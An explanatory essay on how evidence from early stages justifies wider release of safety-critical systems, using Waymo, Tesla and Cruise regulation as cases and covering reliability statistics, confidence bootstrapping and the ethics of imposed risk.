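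Full Self-Driving has had recalls of its own. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software might go straight from a turn-only lane or fail to stop fully at a stop sign. In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that Teslas using the software had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes.

More than two years passed between the start of the Autopilot investigation and the main recall, and the feature stayed on sale throughout. Carmakers in the United States need no outside approval to release driver assistance, even though adding features puts more automated cars on the road than adding territory does. They certify that their cars meet the existing standards, and NHTSA has to find any defect after release. California's permits for automated cars don't apply to Level 2 systems either, because the law treats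 the supervising human as the driver.

Tesla's customers must still supervise their cars' automated driving. The company sells its most advanced package as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and IIHS reported in July 2026 that even Level 3 vehicles were very rare. Despite its billions of supervised miles, Tesla chose to expand its driverless service by territory, starting with one small area. It began carrying passengers in a limited part of Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began running some cars there with no employee on board.

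### How Waymo adds territory

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which automated cars may use the state's roads. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three stages. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy the cars commercially. Under the rules adopted in April 2026, the company must complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and prepare a safety case covering the hardware, the software and its operations.

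Few companies reach the last stage. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six that had received permits to test without one, and described Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit. An average human driver would probably drive 50,000 miles without an injury crash, so the mileage requirement can't be holding the others back, and the safety case has to supply most of the evidence.

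Waymo began testing without a driver in California in 2018, in parts of Mountain View, Palo Alto and three neighbouring towns. The company said it would expand the area as it gained "confidence and experience", Automotive Fleet reported. A company must get approval from California's DMV before adding territory to a deployment permit. If the change materially affects how the company protects passengers, it must also submit a new passenger safety plan to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides.

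California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records one such expansion:

1. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved more of Northern and Southern California, along with a new vehicle called the Ojai. Waymo's territory had until then covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San José in the north and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.
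2. On 28 January 2026, Waymo submitted its updated passenger safety plan to the commission. Twenty-nine organisations and individuals supported it, and two San Diego transport bodies objected.
3. On 1 May, the commission's staff asked how Waymo kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protected riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered two weeks later.
4. On 14 August, the staff approved the plan.

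The process took almost nine months, whereas adding San José in 2025 had taken two. That is slow for software, but the two agencies examined different things. San Diego's transit operator warned that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys, and pointed to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The commission's staff replied that safe driving was a matter for the DMV, which had approved the territory a month before the power cut. The staff asked about disruptions only as part of the passenger plan. When two agencies must each approve a release, both may fail to fully consider evidence that emerges between their decisions.

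The DMV also approved new places and a new vehicle in the same decision. If Waymo introduces both together and its crash rate changes, engineers will have trouble telling which was responsible. Companies have a reason to bundle changes, though. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022) interviewed eight automotive specialists for *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment* and found that even a slight change in a system's speed range requires a revised hazard analysis, which takes weeks to months. Manufacturers therefore tend to save up several changes and analyse them together, so requiring a thorough analysis of every change can make each step larger.

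### A very good record on city streets

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. Over 271 million miles, it counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less common. The company weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, and corrects for injury crashes that people never report to the police.

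Waymo has an interest in the result, but outside researchers have found something similar. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Counting only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, it found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

The overall reduction varied by city. It was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The Austin figure may well be due to chance, and Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Still, a company that had released its cars in all four cities at once and published a single average would have hidden these differences.

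Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another difficulty in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. This matters less if each version is at least as safe as the last, but the company has to show that for each release and can't do so from the total.

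Despite these reservations, Waymo is very probably much safer than the average human driver on the city streets where it operates. But the human benchmark excludes freeways, which were the source of the company's most serious trouble with regulators in 2026.

### Freeways and closed lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without them. The first recorded failures came the following spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, describes one car driving past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more doing so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars better at recognising and responding to closures.

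On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, although Sataua dates the gradual return of passenger rides to late July.

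The problem came back in the autumn. On 5 November three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers driverless testing as well as paid rides, though Waymo can still test with a specialist behind the wheel. The company then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

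Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning places where a person directs traffic (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, that some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and that one recall still had no fix at the end of the month. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered one a few days later (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026).

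Waymo said the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A crash count would therefore have missed the problem, even if it had covered freeways. The DMV acted on a warning sign without waiting for a construction worker to be killed, and a gate should let a regulator do that. Knowing how often human drivers enter closed lanes would help in judging how serious the sign was.

But human drivers make such mistakes one at a time. Five Waymos made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, and seven did in the Bay Area on another, because they all ran the same software. A fault that appears only in certain conditions can stay hidden for millions of miles and then affect every car that meets those conditions.

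Freeways also change what counts as a safe response. On a city street, a car can usually stop when its software cannot work out what to do, and the worst result is often a traffic queue. Stopping in a live freeway lane can cause a high-speed crash, so the software has to weigh one danger against another, which years of good driving at 25 mph would not have tested. According to Waymo's recall report, its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or had failed to recognise the construction zone at all.

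A good record under one set of operating conditions therefore doesn't automatically transfer to another. Waymo's fixes didn't transfer reliably either. Weeks after it improved its response to closures in Phoenix, its cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. The June software addressed both problems, but by November the DMV was still finding "recurrent incursions". Each time, Waymo had a plausible fix that it could deploy across its fleet. Before freeways reopen, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That is a better criterion than whether Waymo has completed a repair, but it would be better still if the DMV said in advance how many closures, and how many kinds, the cars must handle.

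### Cruise: can a regulator reverse a stage?

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

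The car's fallback was to pull over, which makes sense after a minor collision because it clears the road. But a human driver who had just hit a pedestrian would normally stay put and look for her. Removing the driver eliminated the risk of the driver falling asleep at the wheel, but it also removed someone who could have got out and looked under the car.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise at first showed officials video only up to the initial stop, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection may have prevented officials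 from seeing the whole video. They also concluded that the staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

Cruise's release of driverless cars proved mostly reversible. The company had to take the cars off California's roads at once, and within days it stopped driverless operation across the country. It never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. The reversal was easy because Cruise owned and controlled every car. A regulator withdrawing a feature from 2 million privately owned Teslas would have to take it away from people who had paid for it.

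The DMV took 22 days to act, partly because it relied on the company for information about the crash. California's new rules require companies to report more, including system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. IIHS points out that Waymo had been publishing its driverless miles voluntarily but other companies had not, so nobody could calculate those companies' crash rates.

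The same rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather without suspending its whole permit. In 2023 the agency ended all of Cruise's driverless operation in the state. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways but left its city service running. A regulator that can withdraw one stage at a time has less reason to hesitate, because it can stop a service that endangers road workers without shutting down one that is probably preventing injuries on city streets.

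## How much does a safe early stage prove?

A bank that sends 20,000 payments a day through new code will almost certainly notice by the evening if one payment in 2,000 fails. Suppose instead that a safety-critical system handles 20,000 cases a day in its first stage and has a fault that injures someone in one case in 10 million. The fault will cause an injury about once every 500 days. After a two-week stage, there is a 97% chance that the developers will have seen no injuries. If they then release the system to everyone, at 2 million cases a day, it will injure someone about every five days.

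The clean stage did prove something, but far less than the developers needed, and a short calculation shows how much less.

### The rule of three

Call the harmful event a mishap, and suppose that every case has the same small chance p of causing one, independently of the other cases. The chance of getting through n cases without a mishap is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier a clean run would have to be. By convention, statisticians usually stop accepting luck as an explanation when its chance falls below 5%, so the largest p still compatible with the clean run satisfies:

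(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", zero mishaps in n independent cases gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the mishap rate.

The two-week stage covered 280,000 cases, which rules out only faults more common than about 1 in 93,000. The real fault is more than a hundred times rarer. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million clean cases, or about four years at 20,000 a day.

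The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in 20. It isn't the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on what the developers had reason to believe before they started.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to automated cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12 and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Success would show only that the cars were no worse than the average for all drivers, including drunk ones.

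Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to the first of those totals, but the rule applies only if one unchanging system drives all the miles without a death, and Waymo has kept changing its system.

Less serious events are easier to study because they happen more often. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that an automated car matches them on injuries. That record would be weak evidence about deaths unless injuries in the automated car's crashes are fatal about as often as those in ordinary crashes. If the car avoids small collisions but occasionally misreads a serious one, a larger share of its injuries might be fatal.

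Estimating a death rate takes even longer than putting a ceiling on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need 8.8 billion miles to measure a rate like human drivers' to within 20%, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a system safety mailing list, Derek Jones asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes, the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini replied that RAND's conclusion was still right, because a company relying only on accident-free driving must wait a long time.

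Both are right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads is already a release. If the cars were exactly as safe as the average driver, about 96 people would have died by the time the company had its estimate.

### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

Aircraft makers have a harder version of the problem. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

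Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, called such requirements "ultra-high" and argued that testing alone could not show that software met them. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a time T without failing. The observer should then put the chance of it running for a further time t without failing at T/(T + t), which gives it only an even chance of lasting as long again. For an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, the program must already have run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. For a 95% chance, the further period can be only a nineteenth as long as the one already observed.

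Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Common faults appear early, leaving many rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of those faults hardly improves the system, and the repair may introduce a worse one.

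Littlewood and Strigini also examined an argument similar to the case for incremental release. Engineers outside software sometimes reach very high reliability through a series of small improvements, each used long enough to build a convincing record. This works when everyone understands how each part affects the whole. In software, a small change can have a large effect somewhere else, and repairs to some large systems eventually became as likely to make them worse as better. They still favoured small changes, simple designs and separate safety monitors, but did not think these could provide the missing proof.

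*The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached the same conclusion, including for software designed to tolerate its own faults.

Neither paper shows that extremely reliable software is impossible. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year for a long time, but their makers could demonstrate this only after the switches had been in use. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini thought their message still held, but denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit, as some readers had assumed they had. Cheap computers had made far more simulated testing possible. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulator is realistic and correctly recognises a failure, rather than how many tests can be run.

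Strong evidence of a car's safety from before the road tests can shorten them. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, recalculated the 275 million miles for assessors who already had a view of the car's safety. If they were 90% sure beforehand that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death would give them 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If they were only 10% sure, they would need 476 million.

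### Letting each stage justify the next

A developer deciding whether to start the next stage of a release needs to know how likely that stage is to pass without a mishap. This is a more modest question than whether the system will fail less than once in a billion hours. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, answered it with a method they call confidence bootstrapping. A little initial confidence justifies a little operation, and if no mishap occurs, the added confidence justifies more.

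Let P be the probability, judged before the system goes into use, that it has no dangerous fault at all. Suppose it has since run for some time without a mishap, and the next stage would involve k times as much operation. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. If the system has no dangerous fault, both the past and the next stage are certain to be clean.
2. If it has one, let x be the chance that the fault would have caused no mishap so far. The chance that it causes none in the past and the next stage together is x^(k+1), because together they are k + 1 times as long.
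3. The overall chance of a clean past is therefore P + (1 − P)x. The overall chance of a clean past followed by a clean next stage is P + (1 − P)x^(k+1).
4. Since the past was in fact clean, the chance that the next stage will be clean too is:

(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Nobody knows x, because nobody knows how often the hypothetical fault would cause harm. Bishop and colleagues therefore use whichever value between 0 and 1 gives the lowest answer. With P = 0.92 and k = 5, the results are:

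| Chance that the fault would have stayed hidden so far (x) | Chance of no mishap in the next stage |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 97.0% |
| 69% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 99.1% |

A fault that often causes harm would probably have caused some already, and a very rare one will probably stay hidden for a while longer. The most dangerous fault lies in between, with about a 69% chance of having escaped notice so far. Even allowing for such a fault, a developer that starts out 92% sure of having no dangerous fault can be just over 95% confident that the next stage will be free of harm, if that stage is five times as long as the operation already completed. Bishop and colleagues call the length of that next stage the confidence horizon.

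At this rate, a fleet that had driven 1,000 miles without a mishap could drive 5,000 more, then another 30,000, and after seven such stages it would have covered about 280 million miles. Each stage would carry less than a 5% risk of a mishap. The risk across all seven would be at most 8%, since that was the original chance of a dangerous fault.

A staged release can therefore reach the RAND mileage with a known limit on the risk at each gate, which is the best mathematical argument for releasing a high-stakes system in steps. But 95% confidence still allows a one in 20 chance of a mishap in the next stage. That may be acceptable if the mishap is a dented bumper. If it is a death, the developer might want 99% confidence, which would require P to be about 0.98 for the same fivefold horizon.

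#### Where does the 92% come from?

The method needs a probability that the system has no dangerous fault, which a clean early stage cannot provide. Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper shows how hard it is to justify such a probability from a good track record. If a developer's last n projects all succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 92%, a developer would need about 11 earlier systems, all known to be free of dangerous faults.

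Bishop and colleagues think a high P is plausible for a system like a driverless truck in a mine, where a simple monitor can stop the truck if anything is in the way. They don't make that claim for cars sold to the public, which depend on machine learning and operate in far more complicated situations.

They suggest an approximation for those cars. For example, an assessor is 80% sure that a car will have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence in each test stage, which gives k = 3. The company runs one car for a month, then three for a month, then nine for a month. After these 13 car-months without an accident, it can operate for another 39 car-months, or a little over four months with nine cars. The approximation treats a very rare fault as no fault, and it holds for about the first million kilometres. After that, the chance that an acceptably safe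 car will have an accident starts to matter, and the company needs new evidence from simulation and verification as well as more driving.

This version of the method can't be used after a mishap, because a mishap would prove that a dangerous fault exists and reduce P to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe car should have no serious accidents. Later, a large fleet will have some even if its cars are acceptably safe, so the developer will need other statistics.

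### A growing fleet uses up its confidence faster

The horizon is an amount of operation, such as a number of miles. A growing fleet covers those miles sooner, so its horizon in months or years is shorter.

Suppose a factory adds cars at a constant rate and they all drive the same amount. The fleet's size grows in proportion to the time t since production began, so its total mileage grows in proportion to t². If h is the time until the fleet reaches its horizon, total mileage must by then be k + 1 times what it is now:

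(t + h)² = (k + 1)t²

so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t. For k = 5, this is about 1.45t. A year without a mishap supports about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of fixed size. The production rate doesn't affect this result, provided it stays constant.

The values that Bishop and colleagues give for 95% confidence show how much depends on P:

| Prior chance of no dangerous fault (P) | Horizon for a fixed fleet, as a multiple of elapsed time | Horizon for a steadily growing fleet |
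|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10 | 2.32 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 72% | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 7% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The horizon depends heavily on P, the probability that the system contains no dangerous fault. For a fixed fleet, raising P from 92% to 93% doubles the horizon, and lowering P from 92% to 82% cuts it to a fifth. Few assessors could credibly claim that P was 92% rather than 82% for a new system. A developer should therefore calculate the horizon for several values of P and be suspicious of a release plan that works only for the highest.

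Faster growth shortens the horizon again. If the factory doubles production after five years, the horizon at that moment falls from 7.2 years to 5.8. If the fleet instead doubles every year, total mileage eventually does too, and the horizon stays at about 2.6 years however long the clean record becomes.

The start of mass production is a particularly risky moment. In another of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years without a mishap. Its horizon would be ten years if it kept just those five, but adding ten vehicles a month cuts it to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months. This gives the company more time to find a fault before the fleet's use goes beyond what the evidence supports, but it means 84 fewer vehicles in that year.

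### The risk on the first day

Before the first stage there is no clean record at all, so the developer has only its safety claim and some doubt about whether the claim is true. In 2024, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, gave a simple upper bound on the risk per use:

pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

Here qL is the claimed chance of an accident per use, pL is the confidence that the claim is true, and qH is the worst plausible chance if it is false. Take an aircraft whose makers claim one accident in a billion flights. The regulator is 99% confident in the claim, and thinks that the true figure would be no worse than one in a thousand if the claim were wrong. The bound is then:

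0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

That is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times worse than the claim. Nearly all of this bound comes from the 1% doubt, so it would hardly change if the makers improved their claim to one in a trillion. Halving the doubt, or adding a fallback that halved the worst case, would halve the bound.

The true risk may be far below the bound. The bound also depends heavily on the worst case, which can be very bad. Bishop and colleagues (2022) note that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. If the worst case were as bad as Ariane's, 99% confidence would leave a bound of one in 100.

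Accident-free use only slowly lowers the upper bound on the risk of an accident per flight. Someone who starts 80% confident that there will be at most one accident per 100,000 flights needs about 1,000 accident-free flights before the bound falls to one in 10,000. During those flights, the safety of the people on board depends mainly on how few flights there are and how well the fallback works. A small first stage therefore limits expected harm well before it produces much evidence.

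### After an update, does the count start again?

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past, and an update may make that assumption false. Zhao and colleagues point out that if a car has a fatal failure, its maker will probably have to redesign it, which could make the earlier data obsolete.

The strictest response is to start counting again after every change. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars that each drive 1,000 miles a month, and it updates them monthly. Each version would drive a million miles, and a month without deaths would show only that its death rate was below 3 per million miles, a limit about 275 times the rate for human drivers. Even if every version were safe, the company would replace each one before it had driven enough miles to prove it.

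IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes close to this rule, because it accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to the earlier ones. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that this is too strict, because the record of a slightly different version is still relevant. They see the difficulty as deciding how much that record should count.

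Their answer depends on how confident the developer is that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Their example is a company that has tested its cars in City A without a death and wants to start in City B. For each city, the company is 90% confident that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. It wants to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers in City B.

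If the company is 95% confident that City B is no more dangerous for its cars than City A, 200 million clean miles in City A would reduce the number needed in City B from about 80 million to about 26 million, according to Salako and colleagues' formula. If the company is only 80% confident, the City A miles don't help, and it needs at least 87 million in City B.

Even in the favourable case, after about 460 million clean miles in City A, further driving there begins to lower the guaranteed confidence in City B. This happens because a better record in City A makes it harder for City B to be "no worse", so the company's remaining 5% doubt matters more.

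The same method covers a change of software. Engineers have the strongest reason to believe a new version is no worse than the old one when they add an independent monitor that can only bring the system to a safe state. The new version should then fail only in cases where the old one would also have failed. A bug fix gives weaker grounds for confidence because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, though a developer could estimate how often its own past fixes had made things worse. For a car that learns to change lanes, or a diagnostic program retrained on new scans, developers need separate evidence that the new version is no worse.

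### What a clean average can hide

The early stage also has to include the conditions expected in later stages, in roughly the right proportions. Suppose a car drives 3 million miles without a mishap, 1% of them in snow. The rule of three gives an overall upper bound of one mishap per million miles. For snow alone, the car has only 30,000 miles without a mishap, so the bound is one per 10,000. If the next stage is a winter in Minnesota, the weaker bound applies.

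Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how an average can mislead. They tested a program that detects people and vehicles in road photographs. It found 65% of the 24,650 people in the test images and about the same share in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. A real car would see each person in many successive images, so it would not necessarily miss a third of pedestrians. Still, the average alone would not reveal the problem with fog, and 22 people are too few to show how big that problem is.

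Herd and colleagues propose keeping a separate record for each combination of conditions and stating how uncertain each record is. A developer could then see where data is lacking and either test more or keep the system out of those conditions, such as fog. But each added condition leaves less data for each combination. Herd and colleagues' test set, for example, contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the program missed it.

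### Harm that nobody counts

A clean record means only that nobody noticed a mishap. If people notice only one mishap in ten, the upper bound on the mishap rate rises from 3/n to about 30/n. This hardly matters for deaths in car crashes, but it matters a great deal for lost hospital orders, missed tumours and patients harmed by a renewed prescription, because we can only guess how many of those people notice.

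Waiting longer helps if the harm is slow to appear, but if nobody is looking for it, a longer stage only adds unexamined cases. A developer can do better by checking a random sample thoroughly. If reviewers examine 3,000 cases and would recognise any harm in them, finding none puts an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the rate of harm. This limit doesn't depend on whether anyone has complained.

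### When cases are not independent

The rule of three treats every case as an independent trial. Cars with the same software driving past the same roadworks on the same morning are closer to one trial counted many times. As an extreme example, if a million cases came in groups of 1,000, and all the cases in a group always succeeded or failed together, the developer would have only 1,000 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million.

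Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined a less extreme case, in which each outcome may depend on the one before. They calculated how confident a cautious assessor could be as clean cases accumulated. If the assessor had any doubt that the cases were independent, confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero, because a very long clean run might mean only that conditions had stayed easy. The stronger the initial evidence for independence, the longer the simple calculation that assumes it remained a good guide. A developer will therefore usually learn more from ten cars in ten different places than from ten cars on one route, even if both fleets drive the same distance.

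### After the first failure, details matter

Salako and Muhammad's August 2026 paper is mainly about how much detail a developer needs to record. They considered a safety monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous movement. Many logs might record either error simply as a failure.

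While the monitor has no failures, a cautious assessor reaches the same conclusion with or without the missing detail. After one failure, the difference can be enormous. In one example, the assessor is initially 90% sure that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a somewhat weaker limit. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. If the assessor knows which kind of failure it was, restoring the lost confidence can take about 10 trillion more correct decisions. A calculation that ignores the kind of failure gives a figure about 1,000 times smaller.

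Surprisingly, knowing which kind of failure occurred can make the assessor more cautious. The assessor may have trusted the monitor partly because one kind of failure seemed practically impossible. If that kind then occurs, this reason for trust is gone, but the assessor can't tell from a log that records only "failure". If the assessor cannot rule out that either kind was practically impossible, no amount of failure-free operation is guaranteed to restore confidence.

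These numbers come from extreme requirements and deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so the gap in a typical project won't necessarily be 1,000. The direction of the error matters more than its size, because an assessor could use the cautious method correctly and still restart a release much too early. When the assessor can't tell from the log what kind of failure occurred, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possibility and using the worst. Recording the details when the failure happens takes less work, but the developer has to set up the log before the first stage begins.

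## Who carries the risk of the early stages, and who pays for delay?

While a developer collects evidence from an early stage, people in very different positions are exposed to faults that nobody has found yet.

| Person | Did they agree? | Do they gain if it works? | What if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer who opts in to a new feature | Yes, and they can switch it off | Yes | The bank refunds most losses |
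| Patient in a trial of medical AI | Yes, after hearing the risks | Perhaps, though later patients may gain more | Researchers watch for harm and can stop the trial |
| Patient whose hospital changes its software | No | Perhaps | The patient may never learn the cause |
| Pedestrian near a driverless car | No | Only if the car is safer than the traffic it replaces | The pedestrian or their family can sue |

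A hospital can face fewer requirements when it gives an AI tool to all its patients than when it tests the same tool on half of them, even though the full release exposes more people and produces weaker evidence. If the hospital gives the tool to half its patients at random and studies the results, an ethics committee usually has to review the plan, and patients usually have to agree unless the risk is minimal. If it switches the tool on for everyone, it often needs neither review nor consent, because that counts as running a hospital and not as research. For example, nobody asked the veterans in Spokane whether they wanted a new record system.

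Pedestrians are in an even worse position, since they can avoid driverless cars only by staying off the streets where the cars run. They may also get no benefit from the cars, while passengers get a ride and the company gets data.

### Imposing a risk on someone who never agreed

If nobody could put another person at risk without permission, ordinary driving would be forbidden along with driverless cars. But accepting every risk whose total benefit exceeds its total harm would let a company endanger one neighbourhood for the convenience of another.

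The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, takes a position between the two. He starts from a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, which can be outweighed by a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person at risk. Ordinary driving can pass this test, since neighbours who drive endanger each other but can all get to work.

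A driverless car is acceptable if it makes the streets safer for pedestrians. But nobody knows whether it does during the first stage of release, and much of the benefit of finding out goes to people who will encounter later versions.

The risk that a small first stage poses to any one person may be tiny. Suppose 100 driverless cars each cover 50,000 miles a year in a city of a million people, and are ten times as deadly as human drivers. At the US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, they would cause about 0.6 deaths a year. At the national rate, about 116 people a year would die on that city's roads anyway. A small first stage is therefore much easier to justify to the people nearby. But the company's worst-case estimate could be wrong. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be a dominant part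 of the risk.

Compensation helps to meet Hansson's condition, because people who are sure of payment for an injury have less to lose, although no payment can compensate someone who has died. Independent oversight matters because a company that has spent billions on a system is a poor judge of whether strangers should keep bearing its risks. Large medical trials often have an outside committee that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping, under rules the organisers wrote beforehand. A regulator that can suspend a permit plays a similar role for cars.

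Philosophers haven't settled how much of each safeguard is enough. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights are still only sketches.

### The cost of waiting

People also die while a safer system waits for approval. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, reports that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, or about 108 a day. It cites airbags as a precedent. One estimate attributes 320 deaths to airbags up to the start of 2009, while NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives up to 2017. A ban on anything that might kill its user would have blocked airbags and led to far more deaths than it prevented.

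*The Enemy of Good*, another RAND report (Kalra and Groves, 2017), gives the best-known estimate of the harm from delaying automated cars. It compares a policy of allowing the cars onto the market once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with one of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Their model is simple. For each future year, it multiplies the miles that people drive by the human death rate and the automated miles by the automated death rate, and adds the two. The user has to supply the rest:

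- how fast traffic grows, and whether automated cars lead people to travel more;
- how much safer human-driven cars become;
- how quickly people switch to automated cars;
- how safe those cars are at first, how fast they improve, and whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought.

Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. Earlier release saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of them. Waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

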